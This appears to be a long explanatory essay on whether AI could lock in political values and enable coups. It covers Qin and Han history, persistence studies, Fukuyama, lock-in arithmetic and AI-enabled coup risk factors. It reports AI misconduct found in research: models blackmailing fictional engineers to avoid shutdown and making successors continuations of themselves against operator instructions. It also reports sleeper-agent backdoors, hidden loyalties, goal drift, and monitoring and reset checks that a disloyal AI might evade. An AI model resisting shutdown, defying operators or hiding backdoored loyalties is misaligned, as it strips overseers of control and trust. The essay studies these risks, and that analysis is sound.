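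The state of Qin, which governed along Legalist lines, conquered its last rival in 221 BC and united China. Its ruler, the First Emperor, had books burned in 213 BC on the advice of his minister Li Si, and the regime executed scholars. Qin's armies thus ended the open rivalry between the schools of thought, which no school had managed to do by argument. The suppression was less complete than legend has it. Modern historians reject the historian Sima Qian's suggestion that Confucian influence vanished. He wrote the most popular account, but he served the next dynasty and had an incentive to disparage the Qin.

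The Qin dynasty lasted only about fifteen years. The government had drafted huge numbers of people for construction and frontier service and punished them harshly, and many in the conquered states still resented its rule. When the First Emperor died in 210 BC, Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao arranged for a weak younger son to succeed him. Conscripts rebelled the next year, the revolt spread to the old states, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC. Historians can reasonably disagree about how much of this was bad luck, because a capable heir might have saved the regime by easing these burdens, but they might also have been enough to bring it down under any heir.

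Legalism lost its official status, but the Han dynasty kept much of the Qin administrative system, and its early court combined Legalist policies with Daoist beliefs and Confucian ritual. Confucians had little power at first. One of them, Master Yuan Gu, reportedly had to fight a boar in a pigpen after he insulted the empress dowager's favourite Daoist text. According to the historian Liang Cai, whose account What We Owe The Future follows, Emperor Wu employed only six Confucian officials in half a century, whereas twelve reached leading positions in the twenty-five years of Emperor Xuan, who came to the throne in 74 BC. Cai connects their rise to a witchcraft scandal late in Wu's reign, which destroyed much of the old elite and left its posts open. Confucianism then remained the main philosophy of Chinese government, with interruptions, into the twentieth century.

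So the ideology of the state that won the war soon lost power, and one that the state had persecuted lasted for some two thousand years. An observer in 221 BC could have correctly recognized a decisive moment and still badly misjudged which values would benefit. Qin's fall is weaker evidence about a future dictatorship, because the regime depended on a mortal ruler and on conscripts who could rebel, and AI might remove both weaknesses.

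### Measuring effects that last for centuries

Economists use persistence studies to try to measure the lasting effects of historical events statistically. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied a system of forced labour that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 Indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Dell compared districts on either side of the system's boundary, where the land was similar. Household consumption in recent times was about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. She traced part of the gap to large estates, which had developed mainly outside the boundary and whose owners had secured public goods such as roads.

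Morgan Kelly, also an economist, argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many such studies greatly overstate the strength of their evidence. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another in income, climate, religion and much else. Three hundred districts may therefore provide far less information than three hundred independent observations, and a statistical test that ignores this can show a strong relationship between two unrelated maps. Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. The noise often fitted the modern data better than the real historical variable did.

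MacAskill's draft of his 2022 book included some striking results from this literature, among them studies of the long-term harm done by slavery. Criticism from Kelly and others prompted him to commission a review, after which he left the results out. What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* summarise that review, which replicated seven papers and found "moderate evidence" that events and values can affect people's descendants several generations later. The economist Hans-Joachim Voth has defended the field against its critics.

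Kelly's result suggests that some of the best-known measurements of history's lasting effects may be unreliable, not that history has no lasting effects. But even a perfect study of one such effect would be little evidence of how contingent history is in general, because researchers look for events that left a mark and seldom write papers about events whose effects faded. A gap in consumption two centuries after forced labour ended is also very different from a political order that lasts for millions of years.

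### Five views of the long run

The historical record doesn't settle the matter, so the answer depends largely on what one expects to drive events in the very long run. The first four rows of this table list ways premise 1 or 2 could fail, and the last row gives the position that *AGI and Lock-in* defends.

| View | What happens in the long run | What people can change now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | How people live until then |
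| Evolution | Life spreads through space and evolves towards maximal reproduction | How it gets there |
| Moral convergence | Reflection leads intelligent life to one higher goal | How soon it gets there |
| Permanent openness | Nobody can ever predict the next thousand years of choices | Perhaps a great deal, but not predictably |
| Many stable shapes | Society can settle into any of many lasting forms | Which form it takes |

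Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think permanent openness is unlikely, but accept that someone could reasonably argue that any of the first three outcomes is probable. This is consistent with their own view, because people might be able to make many different kinds of society permanent and still end up in the same one.

In 2022, MacAskill put the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, not counting a takeover by misaligned AI. If the risk stayed at even 0.1 per cent in every century, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who expects civilisation to last that long must expect the risk to fall a great deal, perhaps because people settle other planets or because the most dangerous inventions come early. Human extinction might also leave the long run less settled than it seems. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another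 species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived.

Hanson takes the evolutionary view more seriously than MacAskill does. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that values could stop changing either because a single power imposes its own or because competition among many groups selects the values that are best at surviving and spreading. Farming is one precedent for such selection. It favoured larger and more hierarchical societies, and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could weaken this pressure if systems with different ultimate goals are equally good at gathering resources and defending themselves. For example, an AI that wants to build cathedrals can first do everything that an AI that wants to expand would do. This is plausible up to a point, but a group that eventually spends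 its resources on cathedrals will still grow more slowly than one that never does, unless it has already secured its share or can restrain its rivals.

Hanson also doubts that deliberation by experts has done much to change values so far, which is a problem for the view that moral reflection will bring everybody together. Present-day differences don't suggest rapid convergence either. In household surveys from the late 1990s, cited in What We Owe The Future, 34 per cent of Indians and 3.6 per cent of Brazilians were vegetarian. In small samples surveyed by psychologists in 2020 or later, 49 per cent of Indians but only 14 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to alter a baby's genes to make it more intelligent. Defenders of convergence can reply that nobody has yet reflected for long enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions willing to follow philosophical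 arguments wherever they lead might arrive at much the same values. In that case, only institutions that refused some lines of inquiry could permanently keep different values. Convergence would then depend on people remaining free to inquire, so a dictator could prevent it.

The argument against permanent openness is that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of one in a thousand per year becomes over 99 per cent within five thousand years. If lock-in instead became permanently very unlikely, something must have changed to make it so, and that would itself be a kind of stability. The argument is weakest in assuming a fixed chance. If the annual probability fell quickly enough, society might never settle, and people who feared lock-in might work hard to keep it falling. MacAskill nevertheless estimated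 in 2022 that some form of value lock-in has a greater than 80 per cent chance of happening eventually, if civilisation survives long enough, and a greater than 10 per cent chance of happening this century. He did not assume that a single set of values would win.

### Fukuyama and the pull of liberal democracy

Someone could think that much about the future is open but that its political order is not. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the most famous argument of this kind in his essay "The End of History?" (1989) and his book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argued that liberal democracy had no remaining rival with universal appeal, now that fascism had lost and communism was failing. Societies would therefore tend towards it in the long run, even if wars and crises continued.

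Fukuyama described two forces behind this tendency. The first is modern science, which gives industrial states better weapons and more wealth. Every state that wants to stay independent therefore has to industrialise, which requires educated workers and fairly free markets. This explains why countries might become capitalist, but Fukuyama admitted that it does not explain why they become democratic, since authoritarian governments can run successful market economies. The second force, which he took from the philosopher Hegel, is people's desire to have others recognise their worth. Aristocracies and dictatorships satisfy this desire for a few at everyone else's expense, whereas a liberal democracy recognises all its citizens as equals. Fukuyama therefore expected other systems to remain unstable even if they made people rich.

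The main reply is that liberal democracy's victories may have owed more to power and luck than to its appeal. The political scientist Azar Gat argued in "The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers" (2007) that Germany and Japan were economically efficient capitalist states in the period of the world wars, and that they lost largely because they were medium-sized countries with limited resources. The democracies won because the United States, which happened to be both liberal and the size of a continent, was on their side. If Gat is right, the twentieth century looks less like a steady pull towards one end than like the early draws from a Pólya urn, where each chance result makes the same result more likely later. China has since grown rich without becoming a democracy. A defender of Fukuyama can answer that the Chinese people's demand for recognition may take longer to prevail, but this makes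 the theory difficult to test.

Fukuyama later identified another weakness in his argument. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he wrote that history could not be over while science continued, because biotechnology might alter the human nature on which the argument relied. AI could undermine it too. The pull towards liberal democracy that he described depends on states needing educated people to be rich and strong, and on people wanting others to recognise them as equals. Human-level AI could do educated people's work, and a ruler able to design new minds could leave out the wish for equality.

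## How AI could make a political order last

Many rulers have wanted their political order to last forever, but none has had the means to make it do so. Premise 2 is that human-level AI could provide the means.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how a particular important feature of the future will turn out in the long run. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. Many different values might prevail before lock-in, but afterwards everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

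Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "probability" to mean what an extremely well-informed observer would predict after watching millions of similar civilisations, though even this observer could not foresee the weather or the genes of people not yet born. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had instead defined lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. But if an AI was built to dislike a change, it is often unclear whether making that change counts as possible for it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its own definition also has a drawback, because it does not distinguish a society that rashly and permanently adopts its first idea of justice from one that remains open to argument but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its view.

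In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the central cases the rulers could change society at any time and never do. It also suggests a sharp boundary, though there is no clear point at which uncertainty becomes "notable". Finally, a society could keep changing after its course was set. If the United States or China became the world's only great power after somebody built aligned superintelligence, its system of government might eventually become unrecognisable, but which of the two countries it was could still affect how good the future is.

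### Why past regimes fell

A regime's expected lifespan depends on its yearly risk of falling. The figures below are illustrative calculations that assume this risk stays the same every year.

| Yearly risk of falling | Time until the chance of survival is 50% | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | practically zero |
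| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | 90% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 99.99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 99.999% | 90% |

A regime with a 5 per cent annual risk of failure would have to cut that risk by a factor of nearly half a million to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Cutting it by nine-tenths would give the regime only an even chance of lasting 138 years.

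*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four overlapping reasons past regimes fell, without claiming the list is complete. One is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because it would have no outsiders.

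Rulers also age and die. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This fits the arithmetic above, since a dictator who cannot die of old age can still lose a war or face a coup.

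New technology can help new values spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would matter much less once one coalition was dominant and could make as many loyal AI workers as it wanted, because a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless faction enough to overtake that coalition.

The remaining cause is rebellion. A rebellion can succeed if people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, turn against it or stand aside. AI soldiers and officials could remove this danger if they were reliably loyal. Rebels can also succeed if they are strong enough to win even when the regime's supporters resist. That danger could be removed if the regime had a large enough advantage in power.

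### Storing values without loss

Laws and scriptures preserve what their authors wrote, but not what they would have thought about problems they never imagined, such as those raised by new technologies. An AI system could question an institution's founders about many difficult cases, learn the purpose of each rule, and then judge new cases as the founders would have. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, the founders could remain available to consult. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

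Digital error correction can keep such a mind intact. In the simplest version, a computer stores several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value, so the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Several machines can likewise perform each step of a calculation and pass the most common answer to the next step. Keeping the error rate constant for a task of w operations takes roughly w log w operations, which is feasible even for very large tasks.

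An earthquake could destroy a whole data centre, so the institution would also keep copies in different places. Suppose it has ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces any lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a million years, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 100 trillion.

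This calculation fails if the copies share a weakness. Suppose all ten run the same software, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody exploits a flaw in it and erases every copy. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000 rather than 10⁻²⁰, the half-life is 693 years, and adding a thousand more copies with the same flaw would not help. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk from all shared causes must be no more than about 1 in 10 million a year, which is too low for anyone to confirm from a few centuries of experience.

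*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that small hardware faults affect each copy independently, but does not assume this of larger disruptions. It concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy all the copies. The rest of its argument therefore has to address threats from the institution's own staff, natural disasters and enemies.

### AI staff that carry the values out

Preserving a constitution has little use if officials ignore it, so the institution would also need aligned AI staff, which would still make mistakes but would never deliberately work against its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution seeking permanence faces an easier version of the alignment problem than AI companies do. Human-level systems would be enough, so it would not need to control anything much more intelligent than its designers. It could ban unaligned competitors, which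 would let it use slow and expensive safety methods. The AI's values would only need to be close to the founders' values, since even an imperfect copy might be better for the founders than centuries of handing power to people with different ideas.

Only an institution that is already dominant can have the second of these advantages. While rivals are still competing, each has a reason to use whatever AI works best, and by the time one wins, it might already depend on systems it does not fully understand.

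AI staff that begin aligned might not stay aligned. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that learns can change its goals even when it runs without errors. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with the rest of a person's thinking, and AI values might be similar. The concepts in a goal can also change meaning. An AI instructed to protect "citizens", for example, would have to decide whether the word included digital minds once they existed.

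*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several checks, which an institution could combine:

1. Staff doing routine work return frequently to an earlier state that the institution has tested thoroughly.
2. For an unusual or important decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original AI and tells them only what they need to know. It gives different copies the evidence in different orders, then has them discuss the answer. If they cannot agree, somebody investigates why.
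3. Staff that need long experience, such as researchers, work under supervisors that have seen less of the material that might have changed them. The supervisors approve each result, retest the researchers' loyalty and inspect their internal computations.
4. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently, and the majority decides.

A majority vote works well against random drift. If eleven judges each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But a vote doesn't help if the same bad argument would convince all of them. The ten identical copies had the same weakness, but it is harder to fix here because the judges are supposed to share the same values and so may well find the same arguments convincing.

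Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that waits for a signal its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. To guard against this, the institution would have to supervise the AI whenever something unprecedented happened, or read its intentions directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution willing to devote enough resources could probably make its AI that transparent.

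As a last resort, the institution could avoid anything that might change its staff's values. It could pick a safe but imperfect answer to a troubling dilemma, forbid certain arguments, or end philosophical and technological progress. A dictatorship could do this more easily than a free society, which would lose much of its freedom by forbidding inquiry.

### Disasters and rivals

Ord estimated the risk that natural disasters would cause human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, about 1 in a million per year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, even with no other risks. An AI civilisation would have to be about ten times safer to have a 90 per cent chance, which seems feasible. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, but AI could run on nuclear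 power or stored energy. Biological diseases would not affect it. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but the institution would have a billion years or more to leave.

In its discussion of human enemies, *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic superiority, and leaves aside how that institution came to power. The institution could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together had roughly the computing power of a human brain or more. There were only enough chips for a few million AI watchers, but a richer world could make many more. Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. It might even tolerate hostile opinions,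 because it would need loyalty only from its AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about hacking, which might cause worldwide damage in such a centralised system.

They consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They know of no convincing objection to their arguments about alignment and drift, but are less certain of them because they cannot show that they have thought of every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, where it could stop growing and inventing things. If no alien civilisation interferes, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments justify at least a 20 per cent probability that such stability is feasible.

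*AGI and Lock-in* does not claim that anybody is likely to build such a society, but it gives one reason why people might want more stability than they do now. If AI thinks much faster than humans and speeds up invention and war, people might live through centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years and support drastic measures just to survive it.

### Other ways to make values last

An immortal ruler would not need to leave instructions for successors. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. It might be less stable than he suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness, and that copies of Stalin might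 be especially bad at sharing power. But immortality would strengthen the motive to preserve a regime, since even a ruler with no ideology could expect to enjoy power for as long as the regime survived.

Successors designed to hold certain values could preserve them even if every ruler died. MacAskill considers how moral progress might end even in a country with no dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that could choose its children's opinions might end that progress.

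People who could edit their own minds could rule out doubts about the prevailing morality. They could also adopt a preference that protects itself, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey. This would affect the long-term future most if the people who did it were also immortal and powerful.

Settling space could make a distribution of power permanent without anybody intending it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners can keep them indefinitely. Letting settlers keep whatever they reached first would favor groups that were already powerful, while auctioning star systems would favor rich groups. MacAskill thinks settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI transforms technology, because sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would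 probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Unless one group claimed everything, however, space would be permanently divided among many owners rather than ruled by a single ideology.

A regime could start without any of these technologies if it could reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government that can very probably stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill suggests that liberal values could benefit from the same process. The American founders wrote their liberal values into a constitution that has lasted over two centuries, and AI might go on to enforce those values if the United States were first to build superintelligence.

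The process works only if each period is safer than the one before. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, however long the period is. It needs 17 periods to pass a million years, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 per cent. If the chance of falling instead halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. A government could therefore start with ordinary security and become permanent, but it would have to keep finding and removing new dangers, including those it had never experienced.

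### Decay and competition

Hanson's main objection, that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover, applies to the AI staff as well as to the rulers. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that people change their values during their lives and that software constantly "rots". An unaltered program can stop working properly because everything around it has changed. He also sees many good reasons to doubt that AI will keep its values in a separate module, unaffected by whatever else it learns.

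*AGI and Lock-in* describes a system of resets and supervision for AI whose values might drift, so it does not depend on a separate module. A more serious problem for that system is that the AI could become outdated. An institution could preserve the original AI and the computers it ran on, but after ten thousand years of change, the AI might hardly understand the cases it had to decide. Teaching it about the new world could change its values, while leaving it ignorant could lead to bad decisions. Only a power with no rivals could solve this by stopping all change.

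Hanson adds that any ruler of the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think aliens could end an otherwise stable order. This means a dictatorship couldn't last forever, but it hardly weakens premise 2, since even a million years is far longer than humanity has existed.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky admitted that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his argument, made in an earlier series of posts, that this century could be the most important ever. He called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He still thinks that technology could greatly reduce most of the things that have kept societies changing, such as death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural events, and governments' limited ability to see what is happening.

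Competition between societies is the exception, because Karnofsky sees no particular reason why technology would end it. Even governments with complete control at home could still attack each other. He suggests that competition might end anyway if the first country with advanced AI got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were too hard to attack. If competition continued, the future might still be predictable, with the most aggressive and hardworking beings occupying most of the galaxy. A founder's ideology would then last only if it helped its followers compete.

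*AGI and Lock-in* makes a good case that a power without rivals could last for an extremely long time if its AI stayed loyal, but a national dictatorship that used the same methods would still risk losing a war every year.

### Whether today's AI systems keep their values

Researchers can test whether current AI systems keep their values through more training or a long task, but nobody can yet test whether a system would keep them for a century. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally train it further with comparisons or rewards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the last two stages in small models, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. In one model, the average probability of a neutral answer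 about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9 per cent of fine-tuning. The final stage usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers used answers with clearly different values, the final stage could change the model's values too.

How hard it is to reverse an AI model's political preference depends heavily on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned eleven versions of a model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions, then tried to make each version even-handed. A second round of fine-tuning on a fairly balanced mixture worked for all eleven. A method that trains the model to prefer one answer to another needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing party to correct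 an extreme preference. When the training included a reward-based method, some versions could not be corrected with any mixture. Smaller models trained on an opinionated model's answers also picked up its preferences, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A model's values can therefore be hard to change and can spread to new systems, but someone free to choose the training method may still be able to replace them.

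Further training on harmless material can accidentally weaken an AI's values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that had received safety training were then trained on 60,000 educational examples about chemistry. Direct attempts to make them break their rules then succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve an AI's values, because a small number of examples was enough, but they would have to keep the original examples and know that the AI needed them.

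Some kinds of training may produce more durable values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model rewarded for beneficial traits kept more of its good behaviour when researchers later trained it to give bad health advice. They compared it with the same model before any of this training, so the benefit might come from large amounts of reward-based training in general rather than from the traits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) concludes from several such studies that it is still unclear whether a trained character survives later reward-based training.

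Values also have to apply in situations that nobody tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for better ways to train Anthropic's Claude models after AI models from several companies had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve behaviour on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, did improve its alignment in unfamiliar situations. An institution meant to last a million years would need its values to generalise in this way, because its founders could test only a tiny fraction of the situations it would face.

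Experiments on long tasks are relevant to the plan for reset copies. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift found that all the AI agents it evaluated strayed from their goals to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated one of its tests with newer models. The agents traded shares for 30 rounds with instructions to maximise profit, while simulated news and messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued to stray from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

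A fresh copy of the founders' AI could make the same mistake if it read the records of a predecessor that had drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes limiting what such copies read and giving them different accounts of the situation, which might help. GPT-5.1's success in these tests suggests that training can also reduce the problem. But the tests lasted only dozens of rounds, while an institution would have to avoid inheriting serious errors for thousands of years.

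Checking individual systems may not be enough to detect drift in an institution as a whole. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) used language models to simulate conversations between people whose starting values came from a worldwide survey. Even with the least reliable model, only 6.4 per cent of the simulated people drifted by the stricter measure. Yet the mix of values in the simulated population changed, and some rare combinations became more common. Supervisors that looked for large changes in each official could miss a shift like this.

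AI systems may also try to preserve things their founders did not choose. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models could influence how a successor was built. If a model's idea of itself allowed the successor to count as the same self, the model made the successor a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instructions. A system that did this reliably might be extremely stable, but it would be preserving itself rather than the founders' values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The values that different models shared were already in the first version, and later versions mostly added concerns that depended more on context and experience.

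On this evidence, AI values are less fragile than Hanson's comparison with ordinary software suggests, but not nearly reliable enough for a permanent institution. Most of the failures occurred in systems whose makers were not aiming for permanence and had not combined all the checks that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes. But no experiment has come close to showing that those checks could keep the yearly risk of failure below 1 in 10 million.

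### Narrowing opinion without a dictator

Opinions might also become fixed without anybody planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which AI learns people's beliefs, repeats them to the public, and then learns them again from people who now hold them more confidently.

One mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes an imperfect measurement. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each person's a weight of λ₁, and the people add its answer to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. They treat that answer as independent, although it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier. Each cycle multiplies this repeated evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate,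 so the group becomes certain of a false answer. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

With 100 people and one AI, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 to pass the threshold. Real groups may be less vulnerable, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

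Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 people with opinions on contentious claims from Reddit, such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that knew all their opinions. On each of the four topics, the group converged near one extreme. This shows that the process can occur among chatbots that follow instructions about whom to trust, which is weak evidence about humans.

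For evidence about real users, they analysed a year of conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and looked for sudden changes when the site switched to a new version of the model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward after all three switches they could study. Over the whole period, though, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. A separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users found a negative effect on all six measures of diversity, but only two of these effects were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

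The values that AI models express may be becoming less varied. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by successive models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, formed increasingly tight clusters. If people rely on such models for advice, their opinions might become more alike too. That would be much easier to reverse than an AI-enforced dictatorship, because companies could retrain the models and people could stop trusting them. But a ruler who wanted to impose one ideology would have fewer people to suppress if most people already agreed with it.

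## How a small group could take or keep a state with AI's help

Every ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer the country, and workers to produce the wealth that the state taxes, and all of them can refuse. Premise 3 is that human-level AI could do this work instead, which would let a small group take or keep a state against everyone else's will.

The Kapp Putsch, a failed German coup of March 1920, shows how much refusal to cooperate can matter. Troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. But civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay out money, and a general strike shut the city down. Kapp gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his soldiers.

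Soldiers can refuse too, sometimes just by being slow. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 members reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

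### How AI could replace cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways soldiers, police and intelligence officers restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government, or let somebody else do it, if it badly mistreats them or their communities. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI might also help a government predict protests and break them up before they put pressure on it.

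The same argument applies to the rest of the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the administration and prevent uprisings, but would not if AI that followed their commands did this work. If AI also produced most of the country's wealth, the state could manage without most people's taxes. Strikes would then lose much of their power, and in a democracy votes might too.

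States are protected partly because a plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

AI systems might also refuse orders, but copies of the same system will probably all respond to an order in the same way, whereas soldiers each decide for themselves. An army of such copies could make a coup much harder or much easier, depending on how its makers trained it and who can retrain it.

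### The three risk factors

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed the cooperation of many people. The fullest account of how one could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which argues that even established democracies are at risk. It identifies three risk factors: AI loyal to an office-holder, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems.

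A government could acquire AI soldiers and officials that obey the president or prime minister even when the orders are illegal. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because armed forces want a clear chain of command and may be rushing to keep up with a foreign rival. People might not notice the danger until a leader gave an illegal order. By then, AI might have replaced the people who would have refused it.

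Even if a government requires its AI to obey the law, someone who helps build the system could give it a hidden loyalty to one person while it appears to serve its users. If companies use AI to build better AI, that loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next, including those used by customers such as the armed forces. Preferences can already pass between models in a simpler way. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models picked up the opinions of the model that had trained them.

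Two studies provide some evidence on how hard it would be to find or remove a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. An army that bought a company's AI without the right to inspect it would be in much the same position as that team.

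A few people with exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else has could use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyber attacks, while courts, legislators and journalists relied on older systems. The gap could open quickly if AI automates AI research, because a company could use vast numbers of copies of an unreleased model to develop the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system. Without oversight, they could gradually begin to use it to gain power for themselves.

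All three factors could become dangerous before AI can do every task. Censors, analysts and clerks work mostly with information, so a ruler could probably replace them with AI before replacing infantry. For a while, soldiers might then be the only people who could still constrain the ruler by refusing orders.

### Presidents, officers and executives

Heads of government, military officers and company leaders would start from very different positions.

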